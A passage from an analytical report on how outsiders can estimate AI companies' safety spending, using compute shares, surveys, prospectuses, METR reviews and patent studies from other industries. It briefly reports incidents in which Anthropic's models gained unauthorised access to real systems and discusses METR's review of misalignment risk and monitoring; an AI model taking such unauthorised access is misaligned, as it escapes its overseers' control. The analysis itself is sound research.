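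A company could also make its figures look better by looking at the data before choosing which week to report. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but announcing the schedule in advance would remove the doubt.

One week of data also can't show a trend, and conditions inside these companies change quickly. In the same release, Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so its safety compute could be growing fast even if safety's share stays constant.

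A second figure would also need careful reading, because safety's share of R&D compute depends on how much capabilities research the company does. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two disclosures for their imaginary company, one before and one after it moves compute away from capabilities.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, share of all compute | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, share of all compute | 4% | 11% |
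| Non-capabilities R&D, share of R&D compute | 5.9% | 37% |

Compute for non-capabilities research, which includes safety, rises less than threefold, but its share of R&D compute rises more than sixfold. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down. In that case, a large rise in safety's share might come mostly from a cut in capabilities research.

Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. Until those exist, a rival that reported 12 percent might be doing twice as much safety research or only counting dual-purpose training. The first company to publish such a figure can also influence which definition others adopt. Anthropic has an interest in that definition because its chief executive wants companies to coordinate on the pace of development.

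Voluntary reports can also describe progress without giving its cost. In the foreword to Anthropic's public benefit report, Daniela Amodei lists as an achievement that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. That figure mostly reflects what the model can do and how many people used it, so it can't be converted into an amount that Anthropic spent on making the model safe.

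### Survey answers and safety grades

A survey gives every company the same questions, so the answers are easier to compare than figures that each company defines for itself. Readers can also see which questions each company skipped.

The best-known survey of AI companies' safety practices is part of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For its 2025 editions, the institute sent companies a questionnaire on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing, and gave its expert reviewers the answers along with public information. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes the index as a semiannual ranking. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed* (2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies in the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas graded.

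The experts grade companies' practices, so the grades are a poor substitute for a spending figure. A company can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already follows, which costs almost nothing. The experts also consider matters outside safety investment as defined here. For example, they criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", but ending a military contract would not add safety researchers.

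If a future questionnaire asked for safety budgets, the average could be misleading because companies choose whether to answer. Suppose four of nine companies spend 8 percent of their research budgets on safety and the other five spend 2 percent. If only the first four answer, the reported average will be 8 percent, when the true average is 4.7 percent.

Staff surveys are another possible source. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regularly asking company staff how much AI tools speed up their work, with separate results for teams such as safety and pretraining. The results would help an analyst judge whether safety researchers had become more or less productive relative to capabilities researchers over the past year. Researchers may misjudge their own productivity, though, and the company would still decide whether to publish the results.

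### What a prospectus can add

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business and finances. Once the statement takes effect, investors can sue if it misstates or omits important facts, so the company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

Anthropic filed its statement on October 26, 2026. According to the cover page, the information is incomplete and may change, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Although no regulator has endorsed the figures, the threat of lawsuits gives Anthropic a reason to report them accurately.

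*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a close reading of the company's filing. It reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. None of Mowshowitz's ten main findings is a figure for safety spending.

The 6 percent applies only to research compute in one past week. The $800 billion in commitments covers future purchases, and much of that compute will serve customers. Multiplying the two figures to get $48 billion therefore does not give a valid estimate of what Anthropic has committed to safety.

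Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound to investors like a normal company. If so, the direction of the bias depends on the audience. A company has reason to make its safety effort look large to regulators or the public and the cost look modest to shareholders. When an analyst compares a policy document with a prospectus, both may be biased, in opposite directions.

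American accounting rules require companies to report their total research expense for each period, but not to break it down by purpose. Listing safety spending separately would therefore be voluntary.

### Turning a compute share into money

Even with a confirmed figure for total research spending, multiplying it by 6 percent would not give Anthropic's safety spending. Research spending includes wages as well as compute, and safety may have a different share of each. If these are the only two costs, then:

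safety's share of research spending = *κc* + (1 − *κ*)*h*

Here *κ* is compute's share of research spending, *c* is safety's share of research compute and *h* is safety's share of research wages. Safety's share of research spending equals *c* only if *h* equals *c* or the company pays no research wages.

If a company spends $10 billion on research in half a year and safety gets 6 percent of its research compute, the simple calculation gives $600 million in safety spending. The table shows the result for other values of *κ* and *h*.

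| Compute's share of research spending | Safety's share of research wages | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | $570 million |
| 90% | 20% | $740 million |
| 50% | 3% | $450 million |
| 50% | 20% | $1.3 billion |

The simple calculation is roughly right when compute takes up most of the budget. But if wages are half the budget, safety's share of wages matters as much as its share of compute, and outside estimates of staffing are too rough to work out that share.

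The accounts and the compute estimate may also differ in what they count as research. Accountants may class the testing of a finished model as research while the engineers sorting computing jobs class it as part of running the product, or the reverse. Start-ups also often pay staff partly in shares that staff receive only once the company is listed, and the company may then have to record years of such pay at once. Its reported research expense would jump in that period even if its laboratories had done nothing new.

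### Laws and proposals on disclosure

No law in force appears to require an AI company to publish what it spends on safety. In November 2026, Lifland was still proposing regular reports on compute as a first step.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to publish a budget. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That ban might cover a safety compute figure that a developer publishes voluntarily, which would give the developer a legal reason to report it accurately.

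The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document the compute they used to train a general-purpose model, but they don't have to report how much of it went to safety. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice under the Act also agree to give the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. The companies don't have to publish the amounts, and they have wide discretion over what counts as "appropriate".

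A new American accounting rule will require listed companies to show how much of an expense such as research consists of employees' pay, for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. If Anthropic completes its share sale, outsiders should be able to estimate (1 − *κ*) from its annual report for 2027. They will still need to know what share of the pay and what share of the compute go to safety.

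Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that could fill some of these gaps. They designed the measurements to track how far AI is automating AI research, so most would have to separate safety from other work before they could show how much companies invest in safety.

| Proposed measurement | What it records | Use in estimating safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of AI researchers | Safety's share of staff, if the company separates its teams |
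| Time allocation | How researchers divide their hours, according to tracking software | Safety work by people outside the safety team |
| Compute distribution | How R&D activities divide the compute | *c*, if safety is one of the activities |
| Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of AI R&D spending | *κ* |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively easy for a company to track. Time allocation would take more effort, and the software for tracking it raises privacy concerns. But of the four measures, only time allocation would count the hours of an engineer who works on safety one day a week.

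They suggest that outside groups estimate headcount and compute distribution from public sources. They also recommend confidential reporting to governments, with the figures possibly published only as industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals protects commercial secrets but can hide what individual companies do. Suppose five companies each use 10 units of safety compute. If one raises its use to 30 and the other four halve theirs, the total stays at 50.

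Lifland likewise treats public disclosure as desirable but less essential than verification. That makes sense for enforcing a limit on capabilities research, because the auditor only needs to know whether a company has complied. But an outsider estimating safety investment would learn nothing from figures that only the auditor sees.

The same proposals could even end disclosure of how much compute goes to safety. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition of capabilities work proves too hard to apply, regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work and count it as capabilities work. A limit would then be harder to evade, because companies could not get around it by relabelling capabilities research as safety, the way companies in other industries have relabelled ordinary expenses as research.

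### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside checks of Anthropic's safety claims have so far dealt mainly with risk. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic bases its argument there on eight claims, none of which is about how much the company spends. They include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

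METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

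This reasoning shows why a finding of low risk doesn't prove that a company invests heavily in safety. A company whose models are too limited to cause a catastrophe will pass such a review even if it spends little on safety. If its next model is much more capable, the risk may rise even if the company spends more on safety. The finding on monitoring is more relevant to self-reports in general, because the public evidence in this case made Anthropic look better than the fuller evidence did.

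METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, this time from the models of July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible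 interpretations, so readers might have disagreed about it even if they had seen all of it.

To check a company's safety spending, an auditor would have to verify how the company used its chips, decide which computing jobs were for safety, and examine payroll and invoices for the other costs. Some of this may happen at Anthropic, which plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor measurements like its compute shares. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, keeping the right to require narrow redactions but not to veto their reports. These evaluators could confirm the arithmetic behind a figure such as 6 percent and still disagree with Anthropic about which jobs count as safety work.

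## Patents compared with company reports in other industries

In other industries, economists can compare patents with a second record of the same companies' work, such as tax returns, product approvals or sales. Four studies have found cases where one of the records was misleading. They suggest when an AI company's patents or statements would be misleading too.

### Safety patents after the scanner overdoses

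In October 2009 the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans, because of wrong scanner settings. The press covered the story heavily, and patients sued both the hospital and the manufacturer, GE Healthcare. A year later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used the scandal to test whether a sudden fear of a product leads companies to make it safer.

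The American patent office divides radiation diagnosis into 140 subclasses. Galasso and Luo read the descriptions and chose eight that concern safety, including shielding, exposure control and fault detection. They compared patents in these eight with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine, using granted patents applied for from 2005 to 2015. A general increase in scanner research would raise the number of patents in both groups, so they measured only the extra rise in safety patents.

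After the scandal, each safety subclass gained an average of 1.78 patents a year relative to the other subclasses. Galasso and Luo estimate that each would otherwise have averaged 1.63, so patenting rose by about 110 percent. But across all eight safety subclasses, the increase was only about 14 patents a year for the whole industry, so a single company's share would be hard to distinguish from chance.

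Choosing subclasses by reading their descriptions takes judgement, so the researchers also tried a mechanical method. They searched patent titles for phrases such as "dose control" and ranked the subclasses by the share of their patents that matched. They got a similar result when they counted the top 5, 10 or 15 percent of subclasses as safety. With the top 20 percent, the estimated rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so a loose definition of safety can hide a real change.

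Other records support reading the patents as real safety effort. The table shows how each changed after the scandal, relative to a comparison group.

| Record | Change |
|---|---|
| Safety patents | Up about 110% |
| New radiation-emitting diagnostic devices submitted to the FDA | Up about 30% |
| High-radiation scans of Medicare patients | Down about 20% |
| Hospitals' and clinics' installations and major upgrades of CT scanners | Up about 25% |

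Rising demand for scans could explain the extra scanners but not the fall in their use. Fear of radiation explains both, since doctors would order fewer scans and hospitals would want safer machines. The increase in new devices came mainly from applications that mentioned "dose" in their summaries. That evidence would be weak on its own, because "dose" had become a useful marketing word.

Manufacturers also accepted slower image processing in exchange for lower doses. Iterative reconstruction, which builds an image by repeatedly improving a first guess, can cut the dose by up to 80 or 90 percent. The industry had known of it since the 1970s but preferred a much faster method. In 2014 iterative reconstruction still produced less than one image a second, compared with roughly three to seven for the standard method, and some radiologists needed retraining to read the results. Yet about half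 of the CT systems introduced after 2010 offered it.

The companies might have funded this work by cutting other scanner research, which would raise safety's share without raising total research. To check, Galasso and Luo compared the safety patents with patents on medical implants, a field that scanner makers' budgets hardly affect. They concluded that a shift away from other scanner research could explain at most 31 percent of the rise.

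The patent record showed the correct direction of the change but understated the early response. The first fixes were simple, such as showing the dose on screen or warning the operator when it was too high. An industry association published a standard for such warnings in October 2010. Safety patents dipped slightly in 2009 and 2010 and did not show a statistically significant increase until 2013. Galasso and Luo infer that companies began with technology they couldn't patent or had already developed. Demand from hospitals and the threat of lawsuits gave manufacturers a reason to improve their products quickly, whether or not they could patent the improvements.

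Patent data also missed a difference between companies. The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that large and small companies increased their patenting to a similar degree, but large established companies responded much more strongly with new products. Neither measure shows how much each company spent.

### Green patents and environmental ratings

Companies with a poor environmental reputation can also do a lot of environmental research. In *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect*, Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen (2020) studied about three million American patents granted to 11,397 listed companies between 1980 and 2020. They counted 7.76 percent of the patents as green, using an OECD classification. They compared the energy sector, including mining and utilities as well as oil and gas, with other industries that had green patents.

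Cohen and colleagues report that green patents made up 12.11 percent of the energy sector's patents, compared with 5.2 percent elsewhere. The exact percentages are doubtful because they describe dividing each company's green patents by the logarithm of its market value, which would not give a share of its patents. The direction of the difference is better supported, because energy companies also had more green patents in a separate comparison of individual firms.

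Investors often judge companies by environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Energy companies scored almost 9 points below others on the environmental part of one widely used rating, where the average was 57. Energy companies with more green patents scored lower still. An analyst who used these ratings to find companies doing green research would therefore underestimate the energy sector's contribution.

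The ratings are misleading only as a measure of research. They also cover carbon emissions, disclosure and environmental controversies, so an oil company can deserve a low score while doing a great deal of green research. But energy companies also scored about 14 points lower on the component that concerns environmental considerations in R&D, which is harder to defend.

The companies and the funds that use the ratings have different incentives. Cohen and colleagues think energy companies want to keep selling energy profitably, whatever its source. Exxon got an important solar cell patent in 1978, and the sector was already patenting heavily in green technology before the term ESG appeared in 2004, so a wish to please raters can't explain its early research. Many ESG funds exclude fossil fuel companies. According to the published version of *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect*, energy companies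 also attract less money from funds, and additional green innovation neither makes funds less likely to exclude them nor brings in more money.

Oil companies' green patents do not appear to be minor, though the companies may never use them. Cohen and colleagues found that later patents cited energy companies' green patents about 14 percent more often than comparable patents. About 74 percent of the citations came from outside the energy industry, and the companies had developed more than 98 percent of the patents themselves. The patents were also less likely to form thickets, which are dense sets of overlapping rights that can keep newcomers out.

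Their estimates imply that energy companies' green patents were about a quarter more likely to be "blockbusters", meaning among the most cited 5 percent, not roughly twice as likely, as they say. The estimated increase is 1.17 percentage points, and about 5 percent of green patents are blockbusters by definition.

On the second point, companies with more green patents were more likely to sell low-carbon products and earned a larger share of their revenue from them, including within the energy sector. Some companies clearly use the technology. The Norwegian energy company Equinor, for example, has run a large project to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea since 1996. These findings make it unlikely that most of the patents are only for show, but they don't establish how many are in use. The same researchers who made the original claim also ran the tests.

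### Research missing from company accounts

Company accounts can leave out research altogether. *Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) compared companies' financial statements with their patents and found that 10.5 percent of companies that gave no R&D figure had filed for and received patents. This was 14 times the rate among companies that reported zero R&D, which implies that fewer than 1 percent of the companies reporting zero had patents. A company that reported zero therefore probably did no patentable research, but the same can't be assumed of a company that gave no figure.

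Some of the companies with blanks were still active innovators. Koh and Reeb found that those with patents filed about as many as most companies that reported R&D, leaving aside the top 5 to 10 percent. *Mismeasuring Innovation Around the World*, a study of 29 countries, found an even closer match, with patenting companies that reported no R&D averaging 23.69 patents a year, compared with 25.73 for companies that reported some.

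In these cases the accounts understated research. Koh and Reeb looked at companies whose auditor changed for reasons outside their control, and found that those with patents but no reported R&D figure became more likely to report one. A change of auditor wouldn't cause a company to start doing research, so some of these companies had probably been doing it all along. Their most likely motive for leaving out the figure was to keep competitors from knowing how much they were investing. Some may also have thought the amount too small to list separately.

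Patent records also have gaps. *Mismeasuring Innovation Around the World* reports that about 32 percent of the Italian firms it studied sought American patents without seeking Italian ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent of firms in South Korea, Taiwan and China. Searching only a company's home patent office would therefore miss much more in Italy than in South Korea.

When figures are missing, analysts often drop the company or enter zero. Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2022) tested six methods in *Deleting Unreported Innovation* and found that both of these can bias the results. Dropping companies without patents was especially harmful because it could lead analysts to find an effect that did not exist. The paper recommends multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values based on other companies' data. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on the missing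 figures.

### Ordinary expenses relabelled as research

Companies can also overstate their research spending by relabelling, which means reporting an ordinary expense as R&D. Shen (2013) gives the example of MaxWorldwide, which recorded $26 million of operating expenses as R&D for 2001 and 2002. American regulators concluded that the company had done no real R&D in either year. Shen points out that relabelling lets managers appear to keep investing in research even while they cut it.

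China gave companies a much stronger incentive. After 2008, its InnoCom programme taxed qualifying high-technology companies at 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, large companies had to spend at least 3 percent of their sales on R&D, medium-sized ones 4 percent and small ones 6 percent. A large company that met the other conditions could therefore cut its tax bill substantially by raising its reported R&D from 2.9 to 3 percent of sales.

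Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. An unusually large number of companies reported R&D at or just above the threshold that qualified companies of their size for a tax cut. Large foreign-owned companies, which already had low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster there only after losing those rates.

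The researchers fitted a smooth curve to companies well away from the threshold to predict how many companies would have reported each level of R&D without the programme. Among companies near enough to the threshold to respond, they estimated that the programme increased reported R&D in 2011 by about 25 percent for large companies, 17 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones.

Some of this increase was not real research. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, alongside costs such as office salaries and business travel. At the 3 percent threshold, large companies' other administrative expenses suddenly fell by 0.8 percent of sales, more than a quarter of the R&D they needed to report. Smaller companies' expenses also fell at the thresholds for their size, but no group's fell at another group's threshold. The researchers found no sign that companies had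 understated their sales to reach the threshold.

Companies that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't, so the fall in other expenses isn't enough to measure how much companies relabelled. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax cut and the benefits of real research against the costs of expanding research and the risk of punishment for relabelling. They simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted the model until it reproduced the main patterns in the data for large companies. In the model, companies that raised their R&D to qualify had relabelled an average of 24.2 percent of the R&D they reported. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth.

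This is a share of all reported R&D, and relabelling can account for a much larger share of the growth in reported R&D. If a company reports R&D of 3 percent of sales and has relabelled 24.2 percent of it, its real R&D is 2.27 percent of sales. If the programme raised that figure by 16.4 percent, the median in the model, it was 1.95 percent before the programme.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
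| Real R&D, share of sales | 1.95% | 2.27% | 0.32 points |
| Relabelled expenses, share of sales | 0 | 0.73% | 0.73 points |
| Reported R&D, share of sales | 1.95% | 3.00% | 1.05 points |

Relabelling would account for about 70 percent of this company's growth in reported R&D.

Some of the fall in administrative expenses could have innocent causes. A company might really have moved money from its offices to its laboratories, or started to record research costs it had previously overlooked. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the fall had such causes, their other estimates hardly changed. They did not test what would happen if most of the fall did.

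Companies in this case overstated their research spending in their accounts to get a tax cut. They had to undergo a special audit to qualify, but this did not prevent them from relabelling other expenses as research. The relabelling would have misled anyone using the knowledge production function, which links research spending to patents. Relabelled expenses produce no patents, so a company that relabelled more would seem to have become worse at research.

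### Which conditions hold for AI companies

These studies relied on information that is often missing for AI safety.

| What the researchers had | Is there an equivalent for AI safety? |
|---|---|
| Safety work that companies could patent | Partly, for example filters and training methods |
| Patent categories that separated safety or green inventions | No |
| A figure for research in accounts or tax returns | Only for research as a whole |
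| A figure for the expenses that companies might relabel | No |
| Accident reports that did not come from the manufacturer | Seldom |

Much AI safety work produces nothing a company could patent, so the condition about patentability is often not met. The scanner industry's first fixes did not show up in patents, and a lack of safety patents is even weaker evidence of little safety work at an AI company than it was in that industry.

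Galasso and Luo's title search might still work for safety features in AI products. An analyst could rank AI patent subclasses by how often their titles contain safety phrases and see whether a few stand out. If safety patents are spread thinly over many subclasses, a real increase could go undetected among ordinary patents, as it did when Galasso and Luo widened their definition to the top 20 percent.

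The incentive to make scanners safer applies more strongly to some AI risks than to others. Hospitals paid for safer scanners because overdoses harmed their patients and exposed them to lawsuits. Business customers may likewise pay for an AI model that doesn't leak their data. They have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, so customer demand may have less effect on safety research into that risk.

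Energy companies are a closer comparison. An AI developer, like an oil company, can create a risk and also do leading research on reducing it. A company with a poor grade for conduct may therefore still do a lot of safety research, and a long list of safety patents or papers is weak evidence that a company behaves safely. Cohen and colleagues could check whether green patents were associated with sales of low-carbon products, but AI companies don't report separate sales of safer models, so it would be harder to show that they use their safety patents.

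Listed companies publish audited accounts, but they don't have to report safety spending separately. By Koh and Reeb's reasoning, an analyst should treat the missing figure as unknown, not zero. Multiple imputation can't estimate it, because the method needs figures from other companies, and the closest available is Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute for one week.

AI companies do have a reason to relabel other work as safety research. As in MaxWorldwide's case, a higher figure could improve a company's image without any new research. The incentive would be much stronger if regulators required a minimum level of safety work, such as 5 percent of research compute. A company that used 4 percent for safety research and 10 percent for training that made its models both safer and more useful could move a tenth of that training into the safety category. It would then reach 5 percent and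 could report a 25 percent increase in safety compute without changing any of its work.

The method Chen and colleagues used would struggle to detect this. They could see both the R&D figure and the expenses next to it, and they had enough companies to notice a cluster at each threshold. There are only a few leading AI developers, so three of them reporting just over 5 percent might be a coincidence.

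The lack of public accident data is the other large gap. A hospital disclosed the scanner overdoses, the FDA investigated them, and Medicare's records showed how doctors responded. By contrast, Anthropic itself reported the July 2026 incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. California now requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, but outside analysts need public dates and details.

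Even with good accident data, patents would take years to show a response. The increase in scanner safety patents became statistically significant for applications filed in 2013, more than three years after the scandal. If AI companies responded to the July 2026 incidents at the same pace, they would file the additional applications in late 2029 or 2030. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so outsiders would probably not see the increase before 2031.

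## Do the measures agree about the same AI companies?

The researchers who studied scanner patents and Chinese tax returns could check one record of a company's work against another. People outside the AI companies can compare estimates of safety investment with one another, but they can't check them against the true amount. The estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind conflict so much that each company comes first on at least one measure.

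### Three companies side by side

A dash in the table means that there is no usable figure, which is different from zero.

| Measure, with its date and definition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three machine learning conferences, 2019 to 2026, full counting | 51 | 74 | 107 |
| Trend in safety's share of blog posts or indexed papers, up to 2025 | Falling | Rising | Rising slightly |
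| Technical safety staff, September 2025, estimated partly from published work | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Full-time safety staff, March 2026, "safety" undefined | – | About 200 | – |
| Patent families on AI safety | – | – | – |
| Patent families on wider subjects, 2025 | 18, nearly all acquired | – | 1,083 on generative AI, for all of Alphabet |
| Safety's share of R&D compute, July 13 to 20, 2026, self-reported | 6% | – | – |
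| Share of compute promised to safety, July 2023 | – | 20% of the compute secured by then | – |

Only the conference papers and the 2025 staff estimate give a comparable number for all three companies, and they rank the companies differently. Google DeepMind leads on papers and Anthropic on staff. Even matching rankings would have been weak evidence, because two unrelated measures would rank three companies the same way one time in six.

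Dividing papers by staff gives 4.9 papers per researcher at OpenAI, 3.6 at Google DeepMind and 1.3 at Anthropic. These figures would be similar if both measures tracked safety effort well. Anthropic's researchers are unlikely to be that much less productive, but they publish much of their work on the company's own websites, which the conference count misses. The staff estimate also probably missed people at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure falls from 4.9 to 0.4 if the calculation uses the 200 safety staff that Mentat reports from Olson's column.

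Ranking the companies by reputation gives yet another order. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), the January count of blog posts and papers, begins with a ranking its author says is common in the AI safety community, which puts Anthropic first and OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second. Anthropic ranks last by conference papers. The author also suggested that the safety share of Anthropic's posts may have fallen only because the teams behind products such as Claude Code became more vocal.

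### Adjusting for size

Ranking companies by totals favors large ones. Dividing by the number of employees corrects for this, although two of the three workforce figures are guesses. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees, according to Fortune. OpenAI planned in March 2026 to nearly double its workforce to 8,000, so it may have had about 4,500. Olson's count covers these two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, which had just over 11,000 employees in total. That leaves roughly 4,000 for Google DeepMind, or fewer if xAI was large.

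| Measure | Total | Per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Conference safety papers | Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74, Anthropic 51 | Google DeepMind 27, Anthropic 22, OpenAI 16 |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 | Anthropic 17, Google DeepMind 8, OpenAI 3 |
| Full-time safety staff, 2026 | OpenAI 200, the other two about 170 together | OpenAI 44, the other two unknown |

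Anthropic overtakes OpenAI on papers per employee, and would still do so unless OpenAI had fewer than about 3,300 employees. Google DeepMind's lead is less secure, because Anthropic would pass it if Google DeepMind had more than about 4,800 employees. In the last row, OpenAI has a larger share of safety staff than Anthropic, but this would reverse if Anthropic employed more than 102 of the 170 people.

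The papers go back to 2019, so the current number of employees is a poor number to divide them by. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, so dividing by its average number of employees over the whole period would probably move it further up.

Dividing each company's safety papers by its total published output changes the order more. Google DeepMind has the most safety papers but the lowest safety share in the January count, partly because it publishes so much science unrelated to language models. Neither adjustment helps with the patents, because Alphabet's 1,083 patent families cover generative AI for every purpose and Anthropic acquired nearly all of its 18 from others.

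### Statements and conduct across many companies

Larger samples can show whether companies that make public commitments about AI also behave differently in other ways. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) examines responsible AI principles, which are public statements of the rules a company intends to follow. It covers 8,734 firms that held an AI patent or had placed at least five AI job advertisements in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's principles and used archived pages to date them. They found principles at only 125 firms (1.4 percent).

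The principles were much alike. Most dealt with privacy, transparency, fairness and bias, so their wording is little help in telling companies apart.

Ahmed and Jia then linked the principles to job advertisements, papers and patents. Their main calculations cover only the 496 observations with financial data, and adjust for industry, size, revenue and R&D spending. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if there were none.

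| Company's activity | Change in the odds of having principles, per unit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing AI papers | Up about 30% | 0.001 |
| Writing papers with universities | Up 28% | Below 0.001 |
| Advertising for AI scientists with PhDs | Up 22% | 0.004 |
| Advertising for PhDs in deep learning | Up 22% | 0.016 |
| Advertising for PhDs in other kinds of AI | No clear change | 0.576 |
| Patenting AI inventions | No clear change | 0.700 |

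The directions are more reliable than the sizes, because it is unclear what one unit means. Ahmed and Jia describe the variables as logarithms of three-year averages, but the highest value for PhD-level AI job advertisements is 17.1. If that were the natural logarithm of a yearly average, one company would have placed about 27 million such advertisements a year.

Ahmed and Jia suggest that companies adopt principles to recruit AI scientists, who want responsible practices and are scarce enough to bargain for them. The results for deep learning, where the shortage was worst, fit this explanation. Alternatively, companies that do AI research may adopt principles because they understand its dangers better. When Ahmed and Jia included both research output and demand for deep learning scientists, only demand remained statistically significant. That favours the recruitment explanation, but companies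 that publish a lot also hire a lot of scientists, and a sample with at most 86 adopters is too small to separate the two effects with much confidence.

Having principles also doesn't prove that a company spends money on safety. Ahmed and Jia note that many companies cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs. But a commitment can cost a company potential revenue. In 2018, Google withdrew from competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its new principles.

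*Doing versus saying* (Bughin, 2025) examined whether large global companies had put responsible AI into practice. Implementation was patchy, and only a small minority had done it extensively. Social pressure was associated more with designing policies than with carrying them out, and competitive pressure more with carrying them out. Companies with better data, systems and AI staff had progressed further from design towards large-scale use. This makes the recruitment motive look less cynical, because scientists attracted by a company's principles may later help to carry them out.

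These results may not transfer to AI developers. Bughin's earlier article, *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023), covers 1,500 of the world's largest listed companies. It could not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was listed. Many large listed companies mainly use AI that others have developed.

Newer studies measure "AI washing" by the gap between what companies say and what they do. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) defines it as deliberately misrepresenting a company's technological capabilities without investing to match. The paper warns that companies may write cautiously in annual reports but make bolder claims in videos and on social media, which most monitoring tools don't cover. An analyst should therefore compare a company's prospectus with its promotional material before deciding what the company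 claims.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of AI washing in China, reviews how researchers have measured companies' claims about AI and their real investment in it. Early work counted AI keywords in annual reports and earnings calls. Li (2025) used language models to identify claims about AI and compared them with records of AI jobs. Most studies still rely on one indicator of real investment, such as patents or R&D spending.

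The same method could test for exaggerated safety claims, but the result would depend on which measure of conduct the claims were compared with. Anthropic talks about safety a great deal and has hardly any patents of its own, so it would appear to exaggerate seriously if its claims were compared with its patents, but not if they were compared with the 2025 staff estimate. Any company that keeps its safety research secret would also appear to exaggerate.

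### When agreement misleads

A company's safety papers, safety vacancies and public commitments can all increase in the same year while its safety budget stays the same. A company competing for scarce researchers has a reason to let staff publish, advertise safety posts and publicise its commitments, so the three increases may not be separate pieces of evidence for higher spending.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei sees this as a way of spreading good practice, and it may well lead to real investment. But candidates can see a paper or a policy more easily than a budget, so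 rivals have more reason to copy the papers and policies than the spending.

A formula shows how much evidence is lost when one motive affects several indicators. Suppose there are *n* indicators, each equal to true safety investment plus an error. Assume that every error has the same variance, σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of errors. The average of the indicators then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. With *m* independent indicators it would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent indicators:

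*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

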